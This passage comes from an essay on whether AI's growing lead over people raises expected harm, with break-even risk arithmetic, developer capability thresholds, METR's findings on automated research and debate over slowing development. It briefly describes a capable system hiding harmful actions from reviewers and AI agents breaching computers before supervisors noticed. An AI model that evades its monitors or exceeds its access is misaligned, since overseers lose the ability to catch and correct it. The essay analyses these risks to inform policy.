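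| Medicine | Large on some written cases, unclear in practice | A clinician's or patient's decision | A seller who exaggerates what it can do | Sometimes only after years |
| Computer security | Large in price and persistence, unclear against the best experts | Any computer it can reach | Anyone with a few hundred dollars | Often after the damage |
| Laboratory biology | Large on written tests, not visible among novices | A person's work at the bench | People with equipment and materials | In failed experiments |

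AI's largest leads over people have not done the most harm. Chess engines and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are further beyond human ability than anything in the autumn attacks, but they hurt nobody. In computer security, a system can act directly on its target, an attacker loses little when an attempt fails, and many people want to use such systems against others. The ability to act directly may matter most. A dangerous protein design has to pass through a DNA company and a laboratory before it can hurt anyone, while an attack on a website only has to get past the website's own defences. Persuasion, where AI has also beaten skilled people, is more like hacking than chess, because a fraudster can send a thousand messages and needs only one victim.

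However, we can't tell from five fields which feature causes the harm, because computer security has all of them. To separate them, we would need a field where AI acts directly but nobody wants to misuse it, or where misuse is tempting but every action needs approval. The agents' breaches are a partial example of the first kind, since the agents did harm without any criminal involved. These breaches suggest that harm doesn't require bad intentions when a system can act on real computers and its supervisors are slow to notice.

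The record also gives little indication of how often harm occurs. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 5 attacks for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Its compilers warn that these are counts of published reports. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 cases, and in 197 AI merely assisted a person. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, but by then far more people were looking for them.

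Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a month and use AI in 100 of them. If investigators recognise AI's part in 5% of those cases one year and 50% the next, the number of monthly reports rises from 5 to 50 although nothing else has changed. Better recognition probably doesn't explain all of the growth in 2026, given how cheap the tools have become. But to measure the real growth, researchers would have to know how many attacks took place with and without AI, and what share of each succeeded. To measure the benefits of AI, they would also need data on failures, including the AI tools that hospitals tried and quietly dropped.

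## How to decide whether the gap counts as a source of risk

The most direct way to decide whether a widening gap adds to the danger is to make the system more capable relative to people, keep everything else fixed, including its goals, its access and the safeguards around it, and see whether expected harm rises. If it does, the gap is a source of risk under those conditions.

A comparison between a narrower and a wider gap should hold fixed the number of reviewers, their tools and their rules, but let the share of harmful actions they catch change. Suppose ten reviewers catch 90% of a system's harmful actions, and a more capable system hides them so well that the same reviewers catch only 60%. The share that gets through rises from 10% to 40%. Someone who held the catch rate at 90% would assume away this increase and wrongly conclude that the wider gap did nothing.

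Goals are harder to hold fixed, because the training that makes a model more capable may also change what it pursues. Researchers can at least use the same training methods for both models and test them for the same kinds of misbehaviour.

If harm does rise, it could still come from the system's capability rather than from its lead over people. We can separate the two by making people more capable while keeping the system the same. If better-trained reviewers reduce the harm, the lead over reviewers matters. If the harm comes from a weapon that the system helps someone build, making people more capable may not help at all, as Nielsen argued about raising human intelligence.

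Outside the test, a company may drop approvals because its system has become so fast, or hire more reviewers because the system has become so hard to check. The test is worth repeating with people free to respond in these ways, since that result is closer to what will really happen.

### What a larger lead has to be worth

A rise in expected harm may still be worth accepting. Suppose a larger lead adds a benefit $B$ each year and raises the yearly chance of a large loss $L$ from $p$ to $p+d$. The expected gain is

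$$B - (p+d)L + pL = B - dL$$

so the two cancel when $d = B/L$. With invented figures of \$10 billion for the benefit and \$1 trillion for the loss, the break-even $d$ is one percentage point. If the larger lead raises the chance of the loss by less than that, it is worth having on average.

The original chance $p$ has dropped out, so two people can disagree completely about how dangerous AI already is and still agree about whether to widen the gap. That decision depends on how much danger the wider gap adds.

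The break-even $d$ is much lower if the loss is irreversible. In the calculation above, the world loses \$1 trillion once and then recovers. If it lost \$1 trillion every year for 50 years, the total would be \$50 trillion, and the break-even $d$ would fall to 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000.

Nobody could confirm such a small number by observation, because showing with 95% confidence that a chance is below 1 in 5,000 takes about 15,000 independent trials without a loss. Nuclear engineers faced the same difficulty, so the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a severe accident down into smaller failures, estimated the likelihood of each, and combined the results. But Jackson and colleagues warn that this method assumes people can list the ways a system might fail, which they can do much better for a reactor than for an AI system that works in open-ended settings.

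The calculation also adds up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. Suppose the developer collects 30% of the benefit and bears 1% of the loss. Its break-even $d$ is then \$3 billion divided by \$10 billion, or 30 percentage points, while society's is still one point. Any increase between those two figures benefits the developer but leaves society as a whole worse off. The experts surveyed by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* saw a similar mismatch, judging AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks but developers and governments most responsible for reducing them.

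### Mathematics and hacking

If an AI system can only submit Lean proofs to a secure checker, widening its lead until no mathematician can follow its work hardly changes the expected harm. A false proof fails the check whatever the system's goals are. A few true results could do damage. For instance, a fast way to factor large numbers would break much of the encryption that banks rely on. For most theorems, though, $d$ is close to zero, and even a modest benefit outweighs it.

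AISI's Zero Energy range comes close to a real version of the test for offensive cyber skill, because every model faced the same network with its safeguards off and only the newer ones got through. Expected harm from an attacker with the same access would clearly rise for an owner of a similar network with no security staff.

But defenders can use the same models. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers using an older model exploit 30 of them. A newer model lets both sides find all 100, and attackers exploit 60% of the flaws that defenders don't repair in time. If defenders repair 60 flaws, attackers exploit 24 and harm falls. If defenders repair only 20, attackers exploit 48 and harm rises. With these invented figures, the break-even point is 50 repairs. The same model could therefore make a bank with a large security team safer and a small hospital less safe.

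Many cyber losses are reversible. A bank can cancel stolen cards, for example. This leaves some room to learn from mistakes, but an attack that shuts down a hospital's equipment may do patients irreversible harm.

### How developers set their triggers

Developers rarely have a good estimate of $d$, so they use capability thresholds instead. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls a capability *High* if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High system needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

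Anthropic's policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and a separate threshold for automated research. The table gives the main conditions in simplified form.

| Trigger | Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Help to attackers |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Helps experts make a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people | Help to attackers, or a fixed task |
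| OpenAI, cyber, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them | Help to attackers |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people | A fixed task |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons | Help to attackers |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly helps stronger groups to make new and far more destructive weapons | Help to attackers |
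| Anthropic, research, by replacement | Could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost | AI against people |
| Anthropic, research, by speed | Doubles the pace of AI progress | Progress against an earlier pace |

Only the replacement condition directly compares AI with people. A model could reach OpenAI's High level in biology while knowing less than any virologist, if it taught novices enough. It could also outscore every virologist on a written test and still not reach that level, if novices using it failed in the laboratory.

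The speed condition requires as much progress in one year as the old pace would have brought in two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will bring further acceleration.

Doubling progress takes much more than doubling what each researcher gets done. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power normally each contribute half of the progress, and AI speeds up only the algorithms. Algorithmic progress then has to triple for the total to double. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to algorithmic progress, tripling it with the same computers takes nine times the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this kind of reasoning to estimate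 that doubling progress required 4 to 9 times the labour at first, and perhaps 10 times by now, because new ideas get harder to find. She considers the figure very uncertain. On her estimate, researchers could work ten times faster while the company's progress only doubles.

METR's November findings haven't changed the wording of this condition, but Anthropic has since changed its view of whether it meets the condition. On 2 November the company told investors that it might soon do so. METR published its findings on 5 November, and on 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the condition, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR's publication may not have been the cause, because Anthropic already had the underlying data. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the condition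 by itself. METR's findings about research speed don't bear directly on the triggers for weapons or hacking.

Meeting the condition doesn't stop development. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

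A system can also cross a threshold while the danger stays low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public version of Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, but readers of the public version couldn't have known the figure was so close to 2. METR says in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

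### Errors that spoil the calculation

Three mistakes are common when people fill in the numbers.

- **One score becomes general superiority.** METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic covers well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that an index of easily checked tasks could exaggerate the real improvement. Anyone who uses it to estimate the chance that AI will outmanoeuvre a government is guessing at the connection.

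- **One person becomes humanity.** An AI system that outperforms a researcher hasn't replaced a research department. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to replacing all its research staff. The reverse mistake is to feel safe because no AI system can outdo a whole bank, when an attacker may only need to fool one of its employees.

- **A trend becomes a forecast.** Suppose AI progress has just reached twice its old pace. If it stays there, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again in each of the following two years, they will bring 14. Today's data fit both. Epoch AI compares such curves by checking how well each predicts data that it hasn't yet seen, which is better than choosing the curve that looks best. But even a curve that passes can fail if the causes of growth change. Cotra labels her own extrapolation to superintelligence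 within a year as naive, and METR, which saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, says it isn't confident about that.

### Why experts disagree

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds. After each round, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings (the *Delphi method*). If organisations took no additional measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than \$100 billion in losses. With practical measures in place, they still gave five risks a chance above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

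In the survey, dangerous capabilities ranked highest without extra measures, at 21.5%. This category covers skills such as deception, weapons development and hacking, whether the harm comes from criminals, misaligned systems or accidents. The category doesn't depend on whether AI is better than people at these skills, so the survey supports concern about capability more than concern about the gap.

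A catastrophe in this survey may be far less severe than the permanent loss of human control, since a bad hurricane can cost more than \$100 billion. The 18 risk categories also overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. Doing so with a 10% chance for each would put the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 at about 85%. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

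An average also doesn't show why people disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests with opposing views on existential risk disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about the current facts. Values and definitions mattered more in disagreements about whether AI companions are good for people.

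The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about whether people can keep more capable systems under control. LeCun expects gradual progress in which countermeasures keep up. For instance, he expects your own AI assistant to filter out messages from an AI system that tries to manipulate you, as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence would require enormously complex software that stays free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure.

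In the break-even calculation, LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about $d$ and about whether people could recover from the loss. LeCun's filter may work against persuasion but offers little protection against an attack that succeeds before anyone responds. Yampolskiy makes a strong case that nobody can guarantee safety, but a decision requires only an estimate of how much danger a larger lead adds.

The podcast's guests aren't a random sample of experts, and about three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the language models had to infer because the speaker hadn't stated it. Still, if the finding is right, better evidence about how AI systems fail could settle more of this dispute than discussing values.

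### Slowing down

People who called for slower AI development in autumn 2026 were betting that waiting reduces $d$. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it.

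On 30 November Amodei proposed a law under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could extend the wait or block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he didn't propose values for those thresholds. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) says the postponement is meant to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (the numbers that make it up).

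Several critics want a much longer delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level once AI starts building its own successors. A delay of 14 days per generation would then add only 84 days in total, and even 90 days per generation would add less than a year and a half. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that very low risk requires many years of slower progress. Since America's lead over China is much shorter, he wants a pause now and a serious attempt at an international agreement. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

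Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knows when training was due to start and when it actually starts. This is a fair complaint about Anthropic's voluntary measures and a reason to prefer rules that outside inspectors can enforce.

The case against delay is that people miss out on AI's benefits while they wait. Amodei accepts this. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He also argues that stopping altogether would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A delay could increase the danger if a less careful developer took the lead.

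Delaying treatments also does irreversible harm, at least to the people who die waiting. Suppose, again with invented figures, that more capable AI would save a million lives a year from the day it arrived. A six-week delay would then lead to about 115,000 deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 70,000. But it might lower that chance by less, or not at all, if companies didn't use the time to make their systems safer. The delay might also lead to fewer deaths than this, because new drugs need years of trials no matter when the next model arrives.
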